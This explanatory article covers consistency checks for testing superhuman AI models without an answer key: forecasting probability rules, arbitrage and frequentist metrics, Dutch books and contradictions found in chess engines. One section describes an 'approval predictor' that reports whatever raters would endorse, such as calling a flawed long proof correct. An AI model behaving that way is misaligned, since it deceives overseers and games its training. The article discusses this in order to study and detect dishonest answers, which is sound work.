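# Logical consistency checks as a test of superhuman models without ground truth

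## Judging answers that nobody can check

A consistency check is a way to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model without knowing the right answers. The examiner asks the model several related questions and checks whether the answers could all be correct together. If they could not, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can say which. Researchers have proposed such checks mainly for *superhuman* models, which outperform the best people at a task, because people would struggle to correct them.

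Most tests of AI models score the share of the model's answers that match the correct ones, which come from an expert, from running the code the model has written, or from later events. Researchers call the correct answer to a question its *ground truth*, whether or not anyone can establish it, but these tests only work if whoever scores them knows it. While the model is weaker than the people who wrote the answer key, a mismatch nearly always means that the model erred. Once the model is as good as they are, the mistake could be anyone's, and once it is better, the score mostly measures how far the model agrees with people. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) start from this difficulty in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, writing that humans are "necessarily poor proxies for the ground truth" for a superhuman model's decisions.

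### Where the answer key is missing

Forecasts are the simplest case. If a model puts the chance that a treaty collapses within ten years at 30%, no one can score that estimate until the ten years are up, and by then its developers will have replaced the model many times. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen. An examiner needs many forecasts whose dates have passed to judge accuracy well.

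Fluri and colleagues chose chess because people can easily judge an engine's overall play but not its individual decisions. Engines have played far better than any human for years, and anyone can confirm this by letting them play and counting the wins. But no grandmaster can determine whether an engine's quiet rook move halfway through a game was the best one available, because the engine calculates further ahead. An engine with an excellent record can therefore still misjudge particular positions badly without anyone noticing.

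Some legal judgments can never be checked against what would have happened. If a court keeps a suspect in jail because a model predicted another crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it. People also disagree about which decision is right, especially when they want it to be fair as well as accurate, and on moral questions they may disagree about whether a correct answer exists. But two lawyers who would decide a bail case differently can still agree that an extra felony on the defendant's record should not improve the chance of release.

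### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Long mathematical proofs have a ground truth, since each is either valid or not, but few people are able to check them. When OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

Eight months later, OpenAI published much more. Its 6 October 2026 announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, presented a broad range of new results from an unreleased internal model. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI supplied versions of about 42% of the main results in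 Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It released the others only as text and warned that some of these could contain problems.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts after a sign error came to light in a proof, and it revised fourteen more, as Techno-Science reported in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, thezvi noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Repairs of this kind are normal in frontier mathematics, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026). But the withdrawals reflect only the errors someone has found, and few people have had time to read the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious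 ones. He was worried about the more than half that no computer had checked, Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. In late November that proof was still awaiting verification, and a number theorist whose own work it had simplified said he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to *FT* (2026), a 72news.ru summary of a Financial Times article.

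A complete machine check can sometimes establish an answer that nobody could have confirmed by reading. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the argument.

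But it does this only for the exact statement that someone has written in Lean. In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematician's strict sense, and five physicists reviewed the claim. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. A critic objects in the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI has established only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem rules out. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found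 that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Answers are easier to check in mathematics, where software such as Lean can verify proofs, but a person still has to judge whether the software checked the right thing. No comparable tool exists for a ten-year forecast or a bail decision.

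### Two policies that training may produce

The lack of an answer key affects training as well as testing. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it a wide range of abilities but no particular tendency to use them to answer questions well. In the next stage, *feedback training*, people called *raters* look at the model's answers, often two at a time, and say which is better. Raters cannot judge the enormous number of answers that training requires, so developers commonly use their judgments to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how a rater would score any given answer. The reward model then scores the main model's answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a computer can check the result, as with code that has to pass a set of tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Otherwise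 they reward what raters approve of, so the truth of an answer affects its score only to the extent that raters recognise it.

At least two quite different policies (a policy is a rule for how a model answers questions) would do well under such training. A *goodness-tracker* gives its own best estimate of what is true or good, even where raters cannot judge. An *approval predictor* gives the answer its raters would endorse, regardless of what else it has worked out.

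Suppose two models judge whether proofs are correct, and their raters can follow a two-page proof but not a two-hundred-page one. The goodness-tracker gives the verdict it believes is true, while the approval predictor gives the verdict it expects the raters to endorse. On short proofs the two models give the same answers, because the raters spot any mistakes. On a long proof with a wrong sign on page 80, their answers can differ. The goodness-tracker reports the error if it notices it. The approval predictor may notice it too, but will still answer "correct" if the raters would skim page 80, find the proof impressive and endorse that verdict. The two models may be equally good at mathematics, and they would get the same marks on a test made up of short proofs.

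Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described these two policies in 2021. He called the honest one "intended" and the other "instrumental", because it gives good answers only as a means of scoring well in training. He started from a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns from questions that people can answer reliably and the developers hope that it will stay honest on the rest. His instrumental policy also includes other ways of gaming the training objective, though predicting the raters is the most straightforward.

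A policy that predicts what raters will approve and one that tracks which answers are good agree wherever raters judge correctly, so data from those cases cannot distinguish them. Christiano gave two reasons to fear that training might favour predicting people. First, when raters make mistakes, the approval predictor scores higher because the other policy loses marks for contradicting them. Second, a model that already contains a detailed picture of how people think can reuse it to guess their answers, whereas an honest model needs to translate its own picture of the world into human language, which may require a lot of extra machinery.

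According to Christiano, many machine-learning researchers expected the opposite. "Answer as well as you can" looks like a simple rule, and a model that follows it doesn't have to work out what a person would make of the answer. The disagreement is largely about whether following that rule or predicting a person's reaction would be the smaller addition to a model that already understands a great deal, and argument alone has not settled it. A real model might also do some of each, such as giving its best answers about chemistry but telling people what they want to hear about politics.

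### Comparing answers with one another

When the ground truth is out of reach, a single answer doesn't show whether it is right or which policy produced it. Several answers together can show more. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a football forecast written three years before the tournament. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives only 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

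An examiner who knows how the tournament works can spot the contradiction years before the first match, without any opinion about Argentina, but the contradiction does not show which of the forecasts is wrong. The same reasoning works wherever a *consistency rule* holds, meaning that a known relation between questions forces some relation between their correct answers.

Software engineers had this idea long before anyone applied it to superhuman models. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998 as *metamorphic testing*, a method for testing programs whose correct output the tester can't practically know. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points on a large map where every road runs both ways. Checking that a route is the shortest could mean comparing it with more routes than anyone could check. But the shortest route from A to B must be as long as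 the shortest route from B to A, so if the tester runs the program in both directions and the lengths differ, the program has a bug.

Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing. Others had already used metamorphic testing on machine-learning models, usually to check whether an output stayed the same after a change that shouldn't affect it, and in settings where the right answer was hard to obtain but not out of reach. Fluri and colleagues applied it to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, and used a wider range of rules, including the World Cup inequality.

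A contradiction proves that a model has erred at least once. It is much less clear how much a contradiction implies about the accuracy of the model's other answers, or what the absence of contradictions implies. For example, a forecaster who gives every team in a tournament the same chance of winning can be perfectly consistent but nearly useless. Testing whether more consistent models also tend to be more accurate requires evidence from questions whose answers eventually become known.

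The other open question is whether consistency tests can distinguish the two policies. Fluri and colleagues suggest that such tests might one day help to detect dishonest answers, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. An approval predictor is a natural target because raters' reactions can change with the wording of a question even when the correct answer does not, so a model that follows those reactions might contradict itself. It is uncertain whether models trained on feedback contradict themselves in this way, and whether a more capable model would learn to avoid it.

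## Consistency rules and what breaking one proves

Fluri and colleagues define consistency in general terms. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a question x. A consistency rule is built from two relations: P, which can hold among questions, and Q, which can hold among answers. Whoever writes the rule picks them so that whenever P holds among some questions, Q holds among their correct answers. The model obeys the rule if its own answers always satisfy Q as well:

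if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A person must be able to check both relations but doesn't need to be able to check the answers. In the World Cup example, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second".

A violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. If P holds among the questions, their correct answers satisfy Q, so answers that do not satisfy Q cannot all be correct. The violation does not show which answer is wrong, because Q applies to the answers as a set. With the two Argentina forecasts, either number or both could be wrong.

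Passing the check doesn't prove that the model's answers are correct, because many sets of answers satisfy Q and only one is correct. If the correct probabilities were 10% for the title and 80% for the group stage, a model that answered 50% and 60% would pass with both answers wrong. Passing on some questions also doesn't show that the model obeys the rule on others. A single violation proves that the model is inconsistent, but an examiner could prove it consistent only by checking every set of questions the rule applies to, which is impractical for most rules.

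It is harder to say what makes a forecast correct, because an event either happens or doesn't, and 70% matches neither outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) handles this by requiring a rule to hold both for the outcomes and for the forecasts of anyone who accounts correctly for real uncertainty. A probability is then wrong if it differs from the one such a forecaster would give.

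### Rules for forecasts

Most rules for forecasts come from the laws of probability. In the table, f(A) is the probability the model assigns to event A, and f(B given A) is the probability it assigns to B given that A happens. The examples come from Fluri et al. and Paleka et al.

| Rule | What the answers must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 | Over half of US senators will be women in 2035; half or fewer will be |
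| Paraphrase | f(A) = f(A reworded) | Cavendish bananas will fall below 50% of banana exports by 2035, in two wordings |
| Consequence | f(A) ≤ f(B) if A implies B | Argentina wins the World Cup; Argentina survives the group stage |
| Monotonicity over time | Later totals are no lower than earlier ones | How many people will have climbed Everest by 2028, by 2032 and by 2036 |
| And | max(f(A) + f(B) − 1, 0) ≤ f(A and B) ≤ min(f(A), f(B)) | The US passes a law on AI in energy management; Canada adopts a national AI policy; both happen |
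| Or | max(f(A), f(B)) ≤ f(A or B) ≤ min(1, f(A) + f(B)) | The same two events; at least one happens |
| Conditional probability | f(A) × f(B given A) = f(A and B) | The US law passes; Canada adopts its policy if the US law passes; both happen |
| Bayes' rule | f(A given B) × f(B) = f(B given A) × f(A) | A party wins the US presidency; it wins the popular vote; each on condition of the other |
| Expected evidence | f(A) = f(A given B) × f(B) + f(A given not B) × (1 − f(B)) | The space industry's yearly revenue passes $1 trillion by the end of 2027; the Democrats win the House in 2026 |

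Suppose the model gives the American law an 80% chance and the Canadian policy 70%. Both happening can't be likelier than the Canadian policy alone, so "both" can get at most 70%. The law has a 20% chance of failing and the policy 30%, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 50%, and "both" must get at least 50%. By the "or" rule, the chance that at least one happens must be 80% or more.

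Rules of this kind allow a wide range of answers, since anything between 50% and 70% for "both" will pass. An equation is stricter because it fixes the last probability once the others are given. Paleka and colleagues also use the rule f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B) + f(A and B), which holds because adding the two separate chances counts the cases where both happen twice. If the model gives 60% for "both", it must give exactly 90% for "at least one". Another of their equations requires the chances of A and of "B but not A" to add up to the chance of "A or B".

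Under the conditional probability rule, a model that gives the American law an 80% chance and both events together a 60% chance must give Canada a 75% chance of adopting its policy if the American law passes, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A longer version of the rule applies the same multiplication to three events.

The Bayes' rule check calculates the chance of both events in two ways, without asking the model for it directly. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, a 40% chance of winning the popular vote, and a 95% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. The chance of winning both is then 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. To be consistent, the model must also give the party a 76% chance of having won the popular vote if it wins the presidency, since 0.5 × 0.76 is also 38%.

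The expected-evidence rule concerns how a forecast should change in response to news. Suppose a model gives the space industry a 10% chance of reaching its target if the Democrats win the House and a 5% chance if they don't, and gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning. Its forecast today must be 8%, the average of the two weighted by the probability of each result. A forecast of 12% would break the rule because it would have to fall whichever way the election went.

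Monotonicity applies to quantities that can only move in one direction over time. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall, so if a model forecasts a lower total for 2036 than for 2032, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong. The rule is reversed for the men's 100-metre world record, because the record time can only go down.

### Strict rules and looser ones

The same definition covers models that don't forecast. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues derived several rules for such ratings from the rules of chess. When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the rating should be the same before and after. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't affect the game, so the rating shouldn't change.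 In any position, exchanging White's set-up with Black's should leave the rating for the player to move unchanged.

Those rules provably hold without exception, but another chess rule holds only approximately. An engine's rating of a position is meant to be the expected result if both sides play as well as possible, so it should hardly change when the player makes the move the engine recommends. It may change a little because less uncertainty remains as the game nears its end. Fluri and colleagues estimate this change at about one divided by the number of moves left, counting each side's moves separately, and do not treat differences that small as failures.

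The bail rule mentioned earlier, that an extra felony should not help a defendant, is based on agreement among lawyers rather than a law of logic. The rule is as strong as that agreement, which is very strong in this case.

Fluri and colleagues mainly used strict rules so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would miss some errors. They expect that testers of better models, which make fewer obvious mistakes, may have to use looser rules and have people examine the violations.

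Even a strict rule can fail when a forecast affects what it predicts. If depositors read a model's forecast of a 90% chance of a run on their bank, many of them may withdraw their money and make 90% about right. If the forecast is 5%, they may stay calm, and 5% is about right too. A model that answers 90% to one wording of the question and 5% to another has broken the paraphrase rule, although either answer would have been accurate if published. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for cases like this, where more than one forecast would make itself true.

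### False alarms and random answers

Violations can also occur when the rule is sound but the questions aren't related in the way the examiner thinks. Fluri and colleagues give an example set of four supposed paraphrases. One asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and another asks about 100 "casualties". Military casualties usually include the wounded, so a model that finds the second version likelier may be responding to a real difference in meaning. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand but say they may have missed some that readers could take to describe different events.

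Negations go wrong in the same way. Paleka and colleagues give an example question whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. If someone negated only the title, a landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions yes. The two probabilities could then add up to more than 1 without being inconsistent. To catch such mistakes, Paleka and colleagues had a second language model check each set of questions and reject it if, for instance, one question's criteria did not negate the other's.

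Some violations are real but reveal little about the model's view of the world. Fluri and colleagues read the worst negation failures of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2022–23, and found that it had often overlooked the word "not". Sometimes it understood the question and reasoned correctly, but then reported the probability of the opposite event. At least one answer in such a pair is wrong, but the cause is misreading or misreporting rather than a confused opinion about the future. Rounding also produces small violations, since the models mostly answered in multiples of 5%.

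A contradiction can also arise by chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. Fluri and colleagues reduced this randomness by asking each question three or six times and taking the median. They also ran a control in which they asked GPT-3.5-turbo the identical question four times instead of four paraphrases of it. Large gaps appeared in about 6% of the repeated questions and around 30% of the paraphrased ones, so randomness could account for less than a fifth of the large violations. An examiner needs a control like this to attribute a contradiction to the wording.

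Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether random contradictions should count. Logically they do, because two different answers to one question can't both be correct. Fluri and colleagues add that nobody should rely on a model with highly random answers for an important decision. Paleka and colleagues, however, see no reason to throw out an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Their position requires a way to tell large violations from small ones.

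### From contradictions to guaranteed losses

Fluri and colleagues scored each rule on its own scale from 0 to 1. For negation, they measured how far the sum of the two probabilities was from 1, and for paraphrases, the gap between the highest and lowest answers. The monotonicity score depends on how well the order of the forecasts matches the order of the years. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation.

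Paleka and colleagues object that a score of 0.2 on one of these scales can't be compared with 0.2 on another. They also point out that the negation scale scores the pair 0.5 and 0.6 the same as the pair 0.89 and 0.01, since both sums miss 1 by 0.1. The second pair is much stranger, because a model that gives an event an 89% chance leaves an 11% chance that it won't happen, but when asked directly it gives 1%, an eleventh of that.

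Their replacement builds on an old argument about betting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The argument treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance should consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and be willing to buy or sell at that price.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each outcome, for 70 cents and 60 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Exactly one ticket will win, so the bettor collects $1.30, pays out $1, and keeps 30 cents whatever happens. If the two prices had added up to less than $1, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead. The forecaster thought each bet was fair on its own, but together they guarantee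 a loss. Philosophers call such a combination a *Dutch book*.

The same trick works against anyone whose prices break the laws of probability. For example, if two events can't both happen, the chance that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their separate chances. Suppose a forecaster prices tickets on the two events at 30 and 40 cents, but a ticket on "either" at only 60. The bettor sells the forecaster the two separate tickets for 70 cents and buys the "either" ticket for 60. The bettor keeps the 10-cent difference whatever happens, because the "either" ticket pays exactly what the bettor owes on the other two. If "either" costs more than the sum, the bettor reverses the trades.

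The remaining laws are that no probability is below 0 or above 1, and that a statement that must be true has probability 1. Anyone who prices a ticket above $1 will lose money by buying it at that price, and anyone who sells a ticket on a certain truth for 90 cents will lose 10 cents when it pays out $1.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already called such probabilities *coherent*. A set of probabilities is therefore coherent exactly when it obeys the laws of probability or, equivalently, when it allows no Dutch book.

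Philosophers dispute what a guaranteed loss shows about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss occurs only if somebody places the bets. A forecaster can decline them, and a bettor could also take the other side of each, which would give the forecaster a guaranteed profit.

Full coherence is also a difficult standard in mathematics, because it requires probability 1 for every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. A model that gives 60% to a true but unproved conjecture faces a sure loss in principle, though 60% may be the most sensible answer available. Consistency checks largely avoid these disputes because their rules use only relations the examiner can verify between questions, and the imaginary bets are a way to measure every kind of violation on one scale.

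### The arbitrage metric

Fixed prices won't provide that scale, because the bettor could repeat the same trades forever and make an unlimited profit from the slightest contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine that the bettor trades with a *logarithmic market maker*, an automatic bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p dollars if the statement turns out true, where ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it turns out false. A trader who raises the price therefore makes money if the statement is true and loses money otherwise.

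The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee against the model's probabilities in such a market. The bettor finds the lowest profit that each possible set of new prices could yield across all outcomes, then chooses the set for which that minimum is highest. If the model's answers obey the rule, the metric is zero.

For negation the answer can be worked out by hand. Let a be the model's probability for the event and b its probability for the negation. The bettor moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is then:

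- ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b) if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. This gives

p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

and putting that value back into either line gives the arbitrage metric:

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

When b equals 1 − a, the bracket comes to exactly 1 and V is zero, as it should be.

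When the event gets 0.7 and its negation gets 0.6, the two square roots are √0.28 ≈ 0.529 and √0.18 ≈ 0.424. Their sum is about 0.953, so V is about 0.095. The bettor moves the event's price from 0.70 down to 0.555 and the negation's from 0.60 down to 0.445, and makes nine and a half cents either way. The formula for the paraphrase rule is the same, with the second wording's probability in place of 1 − b. A model that gives 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to another gets the same score of 0.095, because giving the negation 60% amounts to giving the event 40%.

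Conditional questions also need the convention that a bet on "B given A" is called off if A doesn't happen, so it neither gains nor loses. With this convention, Paleka and colleagues derive a formula for the conditional probability rule. For most of the other rules, they do the calculation by computer.

An inconsistency counts as a violation only when V reaches 0.01. A forecaster would score about that by giving the Republicans a 50% chance and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, assuming no one else can win.

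### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also use a second measure, the *frequentist metric*, which treats small contradictions as sampling error. They picture a forecaster that has a perfectly good simulator of the world but can only run it a limited number of times, and reports how often each event occurred. Even this forecaster would contradict itself slightly, because the runs it used for one question would differ by luck from those it used for another. The metric compares the observed contradiction with the typical size of such accidents. For negation it is

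v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the model is completely certain. They allow for a simulator that runs 400 times and accept anything within 2.58 standard deviations, which covers 99% of the accidents. A violation is then any v above about 0.129.

The pair 0.7 and 0.6 scores about 0.45, almost nine standard deviations for that hypothetical forecaster. The table shows both metrics for several pairs of probabilities given to an event and its negation.

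| Event, negation | Distance of the sum from 1 | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| 0.70, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.45 |

Both metrics separate the two middle pairs, which the simple distance cannot do. But Paleka and colleagues chose the 400 runs as a tolerance and did not estimate them from how much any particular model's answers vary. A model could therefore exceed the threshold through randomness alone, so the frequentist metric does not replace asking the same question several times.

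### Incoherent forecasts can always be improved

An incoherent set of forecasts is guaranteed to be less accurate than some coherent set, in addition to exposing the forecaster to a guaranteed loss of money. The lost accuracy matters to anyone who uses the forecasts, even though nobody bets against most models.

A common way to score a forecast is to write the outcome as 1 or 0 and square the difference between it and the probability. The average of these squared errors over many forecasts is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. Replacing the earlier pair, 0.7 and 0.6, with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 to 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 to 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 if it doesn't. The reduction is 0.045 in both cases, so we can tell that the new pair is better before learning the outcome.

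We can see why by plotting the two probabilities as a point in a square, with the event's probability on the horizontal axis and the negation's on the vertical axis. The corner (1, 0) represents the event happening, and (0, 1) represents it not happening. The total squared error is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual outcome. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they lie on the straight line between these corners. The point (0.7, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). The segment joining these two points meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, moving to (0.55, 0.45) reduces the squared error by the segment's squared length, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, whichever outcome occurs.

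De Finetti established this result for squared error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved it for any number of events and for every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect the best score only by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.2425 for reporting 65%. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because reporting 65% would lower that person's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

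They proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores strictly better in every possible outcome. They also proved that no rival to a coherent forecast does at least as well in every outcome. The proof follows the picture, but uses a solid shape instead of the line when there are more events, and a different notion of distance for scoring rules other than squared error. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to many *proper* rules of a more general kind, which needn't add up a separate penalty for each event.

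The arbitrage metric measures the same thing. The market maker pays traders according to a logarithmic score, so the bettor's guaranteed profit equals the improvement a coherent forecast can guarantee in that score. For the pair 0.7 and 0.6, the guaranteed improvement is 0.045 in squared error and 0.095 in the logarithmic score. The best replacement forecast for the event also differs slightly, at 0.55 under squared error and 0.555 under the logarithmic score.

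The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but individual answers can get worse. If the event happens, lowering its probability from 0.7 to 0.55 makes that answer worse, and the total improves only because the negation's error shrinks by more. The guarantee also applies only to particular coherent replacements, and others may do worse than the original pair. For example, answering 0.5 and 0.5 is coherent and gives a total squared error of 0.5 whatever happens, but the contradictory pair's total is only 0.45 if the event happens.

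### Passing by answering 50% to everything

A forecaster that gives 50% to every question passes the negation rule, because the two answers add up to 1. It passes the paraphrase rule because it never changes its answer. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes the expected-evidence rule, since the average of 50% and 50% is 50%. It satisfies every probability rule in the first table except one. Similarly, a chess engine that rates every position as a draw would break none of the chess consistency rules.

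The forecaster does fail the conditional probability check. Its answers of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B given A imply 0.25 for both events together, but it answers 0.5. Its arbitrage score on this check is about 0.07, seven times the threshold. It also fails the rule that the probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A", because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5. How much a pass is worth therefore depends heavily on which rules the examiner used.

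Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose a correction for rules that are easy to satisfy. Their method treats each of a model's predictions as a statement that is either true or false, and calculates how often random guesses would satisfy the rule. Of the four ways to assign true and false to two statements, three satisfy "at least one is true" but only one satisfies "both are true", so the second rule is more informative. Their score is 0 for a model that satisfies a rule only as often as random guesses would, and 1 for a model that always satisfies it. A model that put 50% on every statement would score 0.

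This suits statements about settled facts, where a knowledgeable model should be confident. It would be unfair to a forecaster asked about a coin toss, because 50% is the right answer however the question is worded.

Paleka and colleagues instead hope to make the test hard to pass by using many different rules at once. They expect a model without a consistent picture of the world to struggle to satisfy them all. That seems plausible, but a consistent picture can still be a bad one. A forecaster could treat every basic event as an independent coin toss and calculate the probabilities of all combinations from that. It would answer 25% for two such events both happening, 75% for at least one of them, and 50% for either one given the other. It would satisfy all of these probability rules without any information about the events.

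## Contradictions found in chess engines, forecasters and legal models

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on chess engines, language models that forecast events, and models that decide legal cases. Only the chess engines outperformed the best people. The forecasting models were probably worse than skilled humans, but testing them was useful practice for checking stronger models later.

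### Chess engines

An engine rates a position by looking ahead through possible continuations, and each position it examines is a *node*. Fluri and colleagues let Leela search 400 nodes before each rating. They tested three of their rules on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Under these rules, the rating should stay about the same after a forced move, after the move Leela recommends, and after exchanging the two sides' set-ups.

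The fourth rule, that rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's rating, applies only to positions without pawns. These are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 by placing the same four pieces for each side at random. They compared each board with seven rotated or reflected copies and recorded the largest difference in Leela's ratings. The table shows how often this difference exceeded a given amount.

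| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Ratings run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 is a 25-percentage-point change in the chance of winning if the chance of a draw stays the same. Differences that large appeared on about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards. Leela did worst on pawnless boards partly because each had seven chances to produce a contradiction, and perhaps also because they look unlike the games it learned from.

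Some of the rare failures were severe. Rotating or mirroring one position changed the current player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move it gave Black no chance, because White could then force checkmate. A beginner could see that the two estimates contradict each other.

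Letting Leela search further made it more consistent, but slowly. On the recommended-move rule, raising the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the share of positions with differences above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share with differences above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. The decline was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of the search removed a roughly constant fraction of violations, about 30% of those above 0.05 and 47% of those above 0.25. If that trend continued, removing 90% of the remaining violations above 0.05 would take about 80 times as much search.

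Chess engines of about equal strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, one that rates positions with a neural network and one that uses a formula designed by human experts. They set each version's search so that it scored about evenly against Leela, which took 81,000 nodes for the neural network and about 4.1 million for the formula. Exchanging the two players' set-ups changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural network and 1.4% for the formula.

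The formula's advantage came mostly from its deeper search. When the researchers limited its search to 81,000 nodes as well, it played worse and its failure rate on the same rule rose to 4.5%. On rotated boards, the rate rose from 1.2% to 12.4%. These figures are not comparable with Leela's because Stockfish reports a win as certain once it is likely enough, which exaggerates the differences between its ratings.

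### Was Leela superhuman at these settings?

A keen chess player objected online that the experiments had handicapped Leela. Tournament engines search far more than 400 nodes, and the player thought that even 1,600 might leave Leela somewhere between a strong amateur and a grandmaster. On the player's computer, a similar version of Leela solved one of the published examples in about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. It found the winning move in both the original position and its mirror image.

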